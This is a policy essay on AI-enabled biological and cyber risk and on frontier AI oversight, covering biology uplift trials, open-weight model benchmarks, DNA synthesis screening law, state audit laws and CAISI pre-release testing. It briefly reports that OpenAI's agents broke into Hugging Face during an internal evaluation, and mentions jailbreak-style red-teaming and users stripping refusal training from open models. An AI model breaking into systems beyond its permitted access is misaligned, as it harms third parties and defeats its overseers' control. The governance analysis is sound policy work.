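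Two results from the same trial should worry the sceptics. Nine beginners completed the central tasks, five of them using only the internet. Many more people than the researchers expected also managed to grow cells, even without models, although this was supposed to be hard because people normally learn it in person. Some beginners can evidently get past the barrier of hands-on skill within two months. And if a single success could start an epidemic, the most capable participants matter more than the average one.

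Another reply is that the trial, which ended in August 2025, is already old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Since it ended, models have become much better at working as agents, which can operate specialised scientific software themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with such software may produce abilities that testers would miss by evaluating the two separately. The combination could reduce trained people's advantage in the digital part of the work, but it would have less effect on the physical part unless the attacker also had access to an automated laboratory.

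None of this shows that terrorists would create *novel* pathogens, which was Altman's more specific fear. Neither study asked participants to invent one. Someone reproducing a known virus can largely follow established methods, but someone designing a new one would have to find out by experiment whether it works. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against Altman's fear than against the simpler worry that more people will become able to make known pathogens. The safeguards below would help against both threats.

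### Company safeguards and open-weight models

Early evidence counted against the second step of Altman's argument, that companies can block misuse for now. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Some participants had experience testing language models, which may have helped them. The questions also came from benchmarks, and a safeguard aimed at weapons might reasonably allow many of them.

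Most of the models in the study also predated the companies' stricter measures. Axios reported that Anthropic activated new precautions with Claude 4 in May 2025, partly because the model might help spread biological threats, but only 11% of the participants used Claude Opus 4. OpenAI activated its safeguards for High biological capability with ChatGPT agent that July. The finding is therefore a fair criticism of the models of early 2025, but much weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

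OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains how the company tests these safeguards. For the most sophisticated tests, OpenAI pairs biologists with people who know how to trick a model into breaking its rules, since few biologists do. It also guards the model's weights against theft with access controls, monitoring and limits on what can leave its systems. Theft would defeat the other precautions, because a thief could run the model without OpenAI's classifiers.

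Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in that position legally. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the laboratory's first open-weight model, Beam, shows how good such models have become at biology. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, including OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B, on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting failed experiments. A model had to select every correct statement and no incorrect one to get a question right. All 13 scored above 33%, which is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. The lowest score was 43.2%, Beam scored 48.5%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored highest at 59.3%.

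So the third step has already happened, at least for this kind of knowledge. It is less clear how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in biology, because Reflection AI tested no closed models. Across all subjects, the gap in late 2026 was a matter of months. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, similarly wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that open models would increasingly approach "today's frontier", though most of them compete on cost, control and speed.

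The size of the gap between closed and open-weight models matters less for misuse than for business. An older model remains just as dangerous when a closed model improves, so the danger depends on when open-weight models pass the level at which their help becomes a serious risk. OpenAI began treating its own models as High in biology in July 2025. An open-weight model that was only months behind the frontier in late 2026 has probably passed that level.

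At least one open-weight model, Reflection AI's Beam, has some safeguards, although Altman describes such models as lacking them. Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse dangerous requests. In the company's tests across all types of harm, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of these requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. But users can remove this training, as they can an open model's guardrails against hacking. Reflection AI also filtered private data and sexual content out of Beam's training material, but left filters for specific harms to future models. If the material contained dangerous biology, Beam probably learned from it.

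Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially add to the threat from similar open-weight models. This test is reasonable for a single release, since people could still use Kimi K3 if Beam were withheld. But if every developer uses it, open-weight models can become steadily more dangerous without any one release counting as a material change. This is a good reason to accept Altman's conclusion that some defences must work whatever model the attacker has.

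### Screening DNA orders and AB 1864

If a lack of materials is what limits attackers, as the sceptics say, controlling access to materials is a good way to stop them. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from commercial providers. Before filling an order, a provider can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no provider can check the sequence, so their manufacturers have to vet buyers or build the checks into the machine.

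The US government's Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening is a guidance document, last revised in September 2024 according to the legislative analyses of California's AB 1864. The bill, by Assembly member Marc Berman, turns federal screening standards into a legal duty for companies that do business in California.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), the May version of the bill would bar manufacturers from producing benchtop equipment in the state, or selling or delivering it to customers there, unless they followed the 2024 framework. An analysis with the same title by the California Senate Committee on Health (2026) adds that the same condition applied to providers of synthetic DNA, and that a company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1,000.

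The legislature seems to have tied the standard less closely to that one document. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), a summary checked in October, describes the standard more broadly as a framework based on federal law, regulations or guidance. The duty can therefore keep up with new federal rules, but California's protection also depends on the federal government maintaining good ones.

OpenAI endorsed the bill on 9 September, after the legislature had passed it. Lehane called it "an important physical safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats". The bill became law on 30 September as Chapter 852 of the year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). California laws without an urgency clause normally take effect on the following 1 January.

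AB 1864 is probably the closest thing to an enacted version of the April paper's biological safeguard, although it regulates DNA companies, not AI developers. A $1,000 penalty, if it survived into the final text, would hardly deter a manufacturer, and a buyer outside California can still order from a provider that does no business there. Screening can also fail, and Reflection AI includes helping someone evade it among the dangerous skills it tests for. Even so, screening gives another person a chance to notice an attempted attack, and it does not depend on the model developer's cooperation.

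### Detection, countermeasures and the missing market

Screening does not prevent natural outbreaks or stop an attacker who gets material some other way. The remaining defences are meant to limit the damage once a disease is spreading. The first is early detection. One promising technique is metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so laboratories can spot an unfamiliar organism without knowing in advance what to look for.

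Governments can stockpile vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for known diseases but have to develop them quickly for new ones. Better masks and cleaner indoor air can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases even before anyone identifies the pathogen.

In the markets OpenAI proposed in April, a company that develops a vaccine against an attack that may never happen would have few potential customers apart from governments, which tend to lose interest between epidemics. A public commitment to buy such products would give companies a reason to develop them.

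The United States already does this for some medicines, through a group of agencies called the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise and a fund called Project BioShield. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Modernizing civilian defenses against biological threats* criticises the arrangement for concentrating on pharmaceuticals and relying on an outdated list of threats. It recommends that the agencies look beyond pharmaceuticals and that Congress stop tying BioShield money to specific "material threats". The list would be a serious weakness in Altman's scenario, because a pathogen that nobody has made yet is unlikely to be on it. Extending the same kind of purchasing to detectors, masks and air cleaning could plausibly create the markets OpenAI wants, but someone would have to propose a budget.

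### OpenAI's biodefense plan and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI did not propose one in its next document on the subject. On 4 June OpenAI published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a companion to its cybersecurity plan. It lists five actions:

- give trusted defenders access to advanced models for biology;
- speed up research on vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures;
- support early-warning systems, including metagenomic sequencing and the analysis of clinical, agricultural and environmental data;
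- improve diagnostics and the planning of responses, as well as protection such as masks and clean air;
- measure both the risks of AI in biology and its benefits for defence.

The first action is the most developed because OpenAI had already started on it. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery research. In May it added a programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, that pays for selected developers to use the model and helps them launch tools for tasks such as detecting outbreaks, screening or modelling how a disease will spread. Universities, nonprofits, companies with a public mission and other qualified research teams anywhere in the world can apply. Selected US government and allied bodies with approved work in public health or biodefence can get access through a separate route.

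The biodefence plan also relies on trusted access, but for a narrower group than in cybersecurity, where individuals can qualify too. It describes these users as institutions with suitable expertise and governance, and requires experts to review the model's output. It also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which is roughly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The stricter approach makes sense because few individuals could turn a model's advice into a useful defence without an institution's support.

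The early partners are credible. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI can help its scientists choose promising countermeasures and connect computer simulations with laboratory results. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add GPT-Rosalind to a protein engineering system, partly to characterise emerging biological threats. OpenAI has also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development and whose 100 Days Mission aims to produce vaccines against new epidemic threats much faster. This work is planned or at an early stage, and OpenAI's announcement gives no results to show how much the model contributes.

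The rest of the plan is vaguer. OpenAI writes that its work should be measured by outcomes such as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures, but it sets no targets or deadlines. It mentions DNA screening only in passing, though this is one of the few defences that could stop an attack before it starts. It leaves most of the expensive work to governments, asking them to fund facilities to test the results, support manufacturing and improve how they buy technology.

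That division of labour follows from the plan's statement that "biology is physical", which the sceptics would accept. The laboratory work that slows an attacker also slows vaccine developers, who must also run clinical trials and manufacture millions of doses. GPT-Rosalind may help them find a good candidate sooner, but getting the vaccine to patients in time will depend mostly on factories and trial networks that somebody has to pay for before the outbreak.

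## Independent audits of frontier developers

Almost everything the public knows about how well OpenAI guards against hacking and biological attacks comes from OpenAI. The company itself also decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Audits would let an outsider see the evidence behind such decisions.

In the April paper, OpenAI was cautious about audits and did not ask for any to begin. According to its newsletter, the standards and the network of auditors were preparation for a future when a few models that pose national security risks need audits before and after deployment. Altman told Axios that the matter was complex, but he did not say how much auditing would avoid both overregulation and big risk.

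### What the June framework added

The word "audit" can refer to different checks. A compliance auditor checks whether a company follows the law and its own rules, for example whether it ran the safety tests it had promised. A technical assessor examines the models and safeguards themselves, perhaps by trying to get a model to help with an attack. A government can do the same technical work with its own staff, who may also have classified information about the threat. A company can pass a compliance audit while selling a dangerous model if its rules are lax, and it can fail one for skipping a step even if its model is harmless.

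In the June framework, OpenAI separated the three and asked Congress to require all of them:

| | Compliance audit | Technical assessment | Government evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | An independent third party retained by the developer | An organisation certified by CAISI | CAISI |
| What it covers | Safety rules, internal controls and governance | Capabilities, security, monitoring and safeguards | A model's capabilities, safeguards and overall risk |
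| When | Every year | Periodically | Before public release |
| Who gets the findings | Not specified | CAISI | The public, through the developer |

CAISI now seems to be responsible for the pre-deployment audit that OpenAI suggested in April. Private auditors and assessors are left with continuous oversight of the company. This change is sensible because some of the most serious risks arise before a company releases anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so an audit limited to released models could have missed the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, had already recommended that auditors look beyond single systems to areas including internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

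OpenAI wants the technical assessments to focus at first on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones, and on powerful models that companies use only internally. It suggests that assessors could use AI for some of the work. It does not say which capabilities would subject a developer to the requirement, who would pay the assessors, or what would happen after a bad report. A state has since answered most of these questions for compliance audits.

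### How an audit would work in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state went further than California and New York by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

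The law firm Latham & Watkins has described the rules in enough detail to apply them to a hypothetical case. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue promises in its mandatory public safety framework that, before releasing any model, it will finish testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. In 2028, a competitor is about to launch something similar, and the company releases its model with the tests half done.

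According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the company hires and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents it published in redacted form, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. A competent auditor would still only need to compare the test records with the release date.

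The auditor's report must then describe the lapse and the company's reasons for it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, which could mean examining whether the managers responsible for safety had the power to delay the release. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

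The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the early release could well be a violation, though the auditor only has to judge whether the company "substantially complied". The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This company earns $1 million in less than five hours. Bad publicity would probably hurt it more, but the extent of the harm depends on what the company redacts before publication. The state may not see much more than the public does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, mentions that Illinois officials have access to the audit reports, which might let them demand the full text, but Latham & Watkins mentions only the redacted copy.

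If the company had promised less in its framework, the auditor might have found nothing wrong. Illinois prescribes the topics a framework must cover but leaves the company considerable freedom over how strict to be. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology raises the same objection to the June framework, noting that the yearly audit would test whether a laboratory complies with its own framework, not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

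Two other proposals from June 2026, both summarised in the committee's analysis, go further. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed auditors would check developers twice a year and also judge whether the framework itself was adequate. CAISI could refer problems to the US attorney general. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report, including whether they disagree with its conclusions and whether the redactions were appropriate. Either proposal would make it harder for a company to pass by setting itself easy rules. But the reviewer would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is much easier to dispute than whether a test took place.

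The Illinois law still makes an important difference. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works. One state may be enough to bring about this shift nationally, since the leading developers are unlikely to withdraw from Illinois and the audit covers company-wide controls. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three state laws together as a de facto national standard.

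The revenue threshold partly addresses Nemitz's worry about protecting incumbents, since any company above it can presumably afford an auditor. But it may also exempt companies that need an audit, such as one that has raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but has little revenue yet.

### California's auditors without a mandate

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires an audit. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI lobbied against it, called for third-party audits, as Salvaggio recalls. An early version of SB 53 would have required such an audit every year, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill.

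In its July analysis, the committee attributed such failures mainly to a lack of rules on who may conduct audits, which standards apply and who supervises the auditors. It took this explanation from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had a point about the ecosystem, but they wrote the letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors, so the lack of rules was probably not their only objection.

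AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for both the same day, too late to have much influence on either. He added that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, so that one set of standards governs assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not take on a client if they have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their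 independence. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules under certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

SB 813 creates a more selective title, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The same agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and when to suspend them. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It also states that no developer has to hire such an auditor or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

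An early draft of the bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for an audit. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff could prove otherwise. Legislators dropped that clause, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. They were probably right to drop it, since developers would have had a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. But the remaining incentive to volunteer is weak, and demand for the new organisations may have to come from laws elsewhere.

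Illinois is the obvious source of demand for auditors, but its audit duty begins on the day of California's deadline for SB 813 procedures and a year before the deadline for the register. The first auditors in Illinois will probably have to start work without either credential. More states may follow, since Massachusetts is considering a frontier safety bill that includes independent audits, and OpenAI supports the bill.

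Congress could also affect Illinois's audit requirement. The state lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of its own, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This protects the audits as long as Congress leaves state law in place. In the June framework, however, OpenAI asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Khan warns that if Congress did so before CAISI's standards were ready, there would be nothing yet to replace the state rules.

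### When the client pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it. Illinois bans making an auditor's pay conditional on the audit's result, and California's SB 813 does the same for its verification organisations. These bans rule out the crudest form of pressure, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Financial auditing shows how serious this conflict of interest can be, because companies also pay the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act left companies paying for their own audits but banned auditors from selling them most kinds of consulting and required the lead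 partner on an audit to step aside after five years. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

Khan recommends similar remedies for AI: rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer choose them. OpenAI proposed neither in the June framework, and neither appears in Latham & Watkins' account of the Illinois law. California weakened one of its rules. A draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the final version mentions only a ban during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has much the same conflict of interest as one who hopes to keep the developer as a client.

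The market for AI audits is also much smaller. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. A large accounting firm can lose a major client and still have hundreds of others, but a firm specializing in frontier AI would lose a fifth of its potential customers. The same laboratories may already pay some of the qualified specialists to test their models. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude these specialists and worsen the shortage of auditors.

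A better solution is to separate payment from the choice of auditor. Anthropic suggested government money or a shared fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. It could charge them for audits in the same way and assign the auditors itself, so the companies would still pay but would lose most of their leverage over the auditors.

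### Secrets, skills and standards

To do the job properly, an auditor may need to see unreleased models, security arrangements and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak, and California's SB 813 lets the state suspend a verification organisation for lapses in cybersecurity. The restrictions that Illinois allows are therefore reasonable in principle, but an auditor who could not take notes would struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputed it. Anthropic's proposed restrictions are better because they would bar evaluators from copying or disclosing confidential information but otherwise leave them largely free to publish their concerns.

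Few people are qualified to do this work. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or the independence the law requires. It suggests that firms from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity auditing could learn the work in time for 2028. OpenAI wants CAISI to support new assessment organisations with grants. Khan thinks such support is probably necessary, but says that building a profession takes years and that the body awarding the grants will influence which methods remain in use.

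The lack of standards is harder to fix with money. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed on any for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels to make clear what a given audit can and cannot conclude. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The scale would help readers of an audit report avoid mistaking a narrow check of procedures for proof that a model is safe.

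Compliance audits can tolerate imperfect standards, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran a promised test without knowing how well the test predicts real danger. Technical assessments depend much more on good measurement, and OpenAI wants them to start with recursive self-improvement, for which no accepted measure exists. It asks CAISI to develop one with the developers, who would also supply the data. Khan sees developing this measure as the most lasting source of influence in the framework, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She would let the companies contribute, since their expertise is hard to replace, but would have CAISI publish its methods, get them independently validated and keep the final say.

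Khan also questions whether the United States needs private assessors. The government uses them in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, because there are too many services for officials to check. She argues that with about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and harder for the industry to capture. They would not depend on the companies for income, and could more easily use classified information. The number of assessments could still grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, so she considers a mix of public and private assessors reasonable.

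Khan's argument is strong for technical assessments, where secrecy and scarce expertise matter most. It is weaker for compliance audits, which need less secrecy and expertise and which Illinois has already assigned to private firms. Government assessors would also have conflicts of interest. As Khan says, a credible evaluator has to recruit people who have worked at the frontier laboratories, and many of them could later go back for much higher pay.

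## Government testing before release

In the June framework, OpenAI asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before a company releases one of the most capable models, but it does not want CAISI to have the power to block the release. As of December 2026, all three main proposals before Congress would give the government that power. By then, the Trump administration had already forced two models off the market without a law written for that purpose.

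### From the April paper to the June framework

The April paper gave the government a fairly modest role in checking frontier models, mainly strengthening CAISI and preparing standards for later audits. In a passage Crews quotes, OpenAI listed research funding, workforce development, "market-shaping tools, and targeted regulation" as instruments of industrial policy in general.

Eight weeks later, OpenAI had a much fuller plan. The release note, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), divides it into three parts: turning the state safety laws into a federal law, strengthening CAISI, and preparing the rest of the government for AI risks.

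The federal law would resemble laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to assess their models for severe risks, explain publicly how they manage those risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, undergo audits and report incidents. They could not retaliate against employees who report problems. OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", because the states try out the rules and Congress then adopts them. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks. States could still legislate on other matters, such as electricity and education.

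Under the blueprint, CAISI would become permanent, with its own legal powers and budget. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive pay and bring in industry researchers temporarily. National security agencies would lend it staff and data on cyber, biological and other weapons, and it would get access to classified computers that can run frontier models. OpenAI wants Congress to build up this capacity and make the evaluations mandatory only once CAISI can carry them out.

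Other federal agencies would have to ban frontier systems that had not undergone "a recognized safety evaluation" from government-owned systems and devices. They would also have to stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. Several of the April safeguards, including the containment playbooks, appear only near the end of the June framework, where OpenAI asks agencies to study their feasibility and cost.

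### One model's path through CAISI

Suppose Congress has enacted all this and given CAISI 45 days for each evaluation. (OpenAI wants a deadline in the statute but doesn't suggest a number.) In March a developer finishes a model that is much better than its predecessor at hacking and biology, and it plans to release the model in May. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The developer establishes that the model is capable enough to need an evaluation. OpenAI says only that the requirement should be "narrowly targeted", so Congress or CAISI would have to define the threshold.
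2. It gives CAISI the model together with its safeguards, because the evaluation covers the system the public would use. It may let outside researchers test the model at the same time.
3. CAISI finds that a skilled tester can get past the biology safeguards in an afternoon. It recommends a better classifier and, until that is ready, no access to the model's advanced biology skills.
4. The developer decides what to do. It can follow the advice or release the model in May unchanged, but either way it must publish the findings and its response to them.
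5. In July it releases an improved version, which needs a new evaluation only if the changes cross a threshold set in advance.

Now suppose two competitors submitted models in the same month and CAISI has only enough classified computing to test one at a time. By day 45, it has finished the hacking tests but not started the biology tests. The developer may release the model without penalty, and neither CAISI nor the public knows about the weak safeguards.

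The purchasing ban might still give the developer a reason to wait. A half-tested model has presumably not undergone a recognised evaluation, so federal agencies could not use it. That would matter to a company with large government contracts. But OpenAI does not say that CAISI must carry out the evaluation, so a test by another organisation might be enough.

Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. That capacity was so poor in June 2026 that CAISI would have missed most of its deadlines. In *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional, former White House adviser Dean Ball writes that the administration hired a CAISI director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. Ball also cites reports that much of CAISI's staff was under a stop-work order for a good part of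 the period after Anthropic announced Mythos, and could not contact other agencies.

The missed-deadline rule has a sensible purpose, since an underfunded agency could otherwise block models by doing nothing. Congress could make the rule harder to exploit by counting the time only from when CAISI gets full access to the model. It could also limit an untested model to vetted users until CAISI finishes its evaluation.

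### Reception of the June framework

Most people who follow AI policy closely thought the framework was better than they had expected from OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* called it a serious starting point and quoted several other reactions. Ball, who later that month described OpenAI as his future employer, thought it reasonable. He liked that a civilian agency would do the testing, mostly without classification, and saw this as the way to keep the tests from becoming a licensing system.

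Mowshowitz was mainly concerned about the trade with the states. He worried that Congress would weaken the state rules further, that the federal government might enforce them selectively or not at all if it were solely in charge, and that Congress might never return to the subject once it had overridden state law. He also thought fines of a million dollars were far too small. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had praised parts of the April paper, was also wary of giving up the states' powers.

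The journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out that OpenAI did not make clear what should happen if an evaluation suggested a model was too dangerous to deploy. Mowshowitz replied, in effect, that the law might not need to settle this, because if the result were alarming enough, the national security agencies would act with or without authorisation from Congress, and the laboratories would cooperate.

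Liability is one other backstop. OpenAI writes that the law should preserve it for severe harms and grant no "blanket safe harbors". In the imaginary case, a developer that ignored CAISI's advice would have published the evidence against itself, which victims of an attack could use in court. That might deter a cautious company more than any fine. However, Khan points out that OpenAI states liability as a single principle, leaves the working standard to others, and never defines the "severe risk" on which several of the duties depend.

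### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject on 2 June, the date on OpenAI's framework. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, whereas the draft would have allowed up to 90, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult.

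The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave those agencies 60 days to set up a testing process. They were to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. Under the order, nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

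Unlike OpenAI's plan, this one is voluntary, and it differs in other ways too. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count, whereas OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate models and developers to publish the findings. The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release.

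The order's cyber defence provisions are closer to what OpenAI had asked for. The order creates a clearinghouse, run with voluntary industry help, to find software flaws and coordinate patch distribution. It also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### Models the government held back

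The government turned to compulsion ten days after the voluntary system began. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. These dates come from *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had launched three days before the withdrawal. Export controls are designed to restrict what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, not to determine whether a product is safe to sell at home.

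OpenAI avoided the same treatment by cooperating. At the government's request, it initially released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of American companies.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that the order had become an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. He thought even the administration could not say which standards a company would have to meet, so it would refuse every request for a general release until it had some. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable was back within three weeks and OpenAI released the more dangerous Astra in September. His complaint about secrecy has held up better. In early September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for reviewing models. Two months later, the White House was still refusing to release information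 about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Altman told Axios that the review of Astra was a "productive process". He stressed that it was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." After what happened to Anthropic in June, any company with a new model to sell would have taken a considerable risk by refusing.

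The episode also weakens the argument that testing by a civilian agency would prevent licensing. CAISI is part of the civilian department that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Under the June framework, CAISI's director could report to the Commerce Secretary. The director would have no power to act on an alarming test result, but the Secretary could respond to it with export controls. OpenAI's plan limits what CAISI may do but leaves the rest of the government's existing powers in place.

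### Who may stop a release

On 10 June, two days before Anthropic lost access to its own models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the executive order should go further and that the government should have the legal power to stop dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a detailed proposal, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls the Advanced AI Framework.

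The proposal is modeled on aviation regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or withdraw one already in use, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground it later.

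By October Anthropic seemed to have had second thoughts. Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that, to stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The court would give no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce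 them against everyone. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act and began as a bipartisan House bill, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for transparency, independent audits and incident reports that vary with the size of the developer. Like its predecessor, the bill would have overridden state safety laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far but worse than nothing as written, because it displaced so much state law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override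 state law, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how the blocking power works. None would override stronger state laws.

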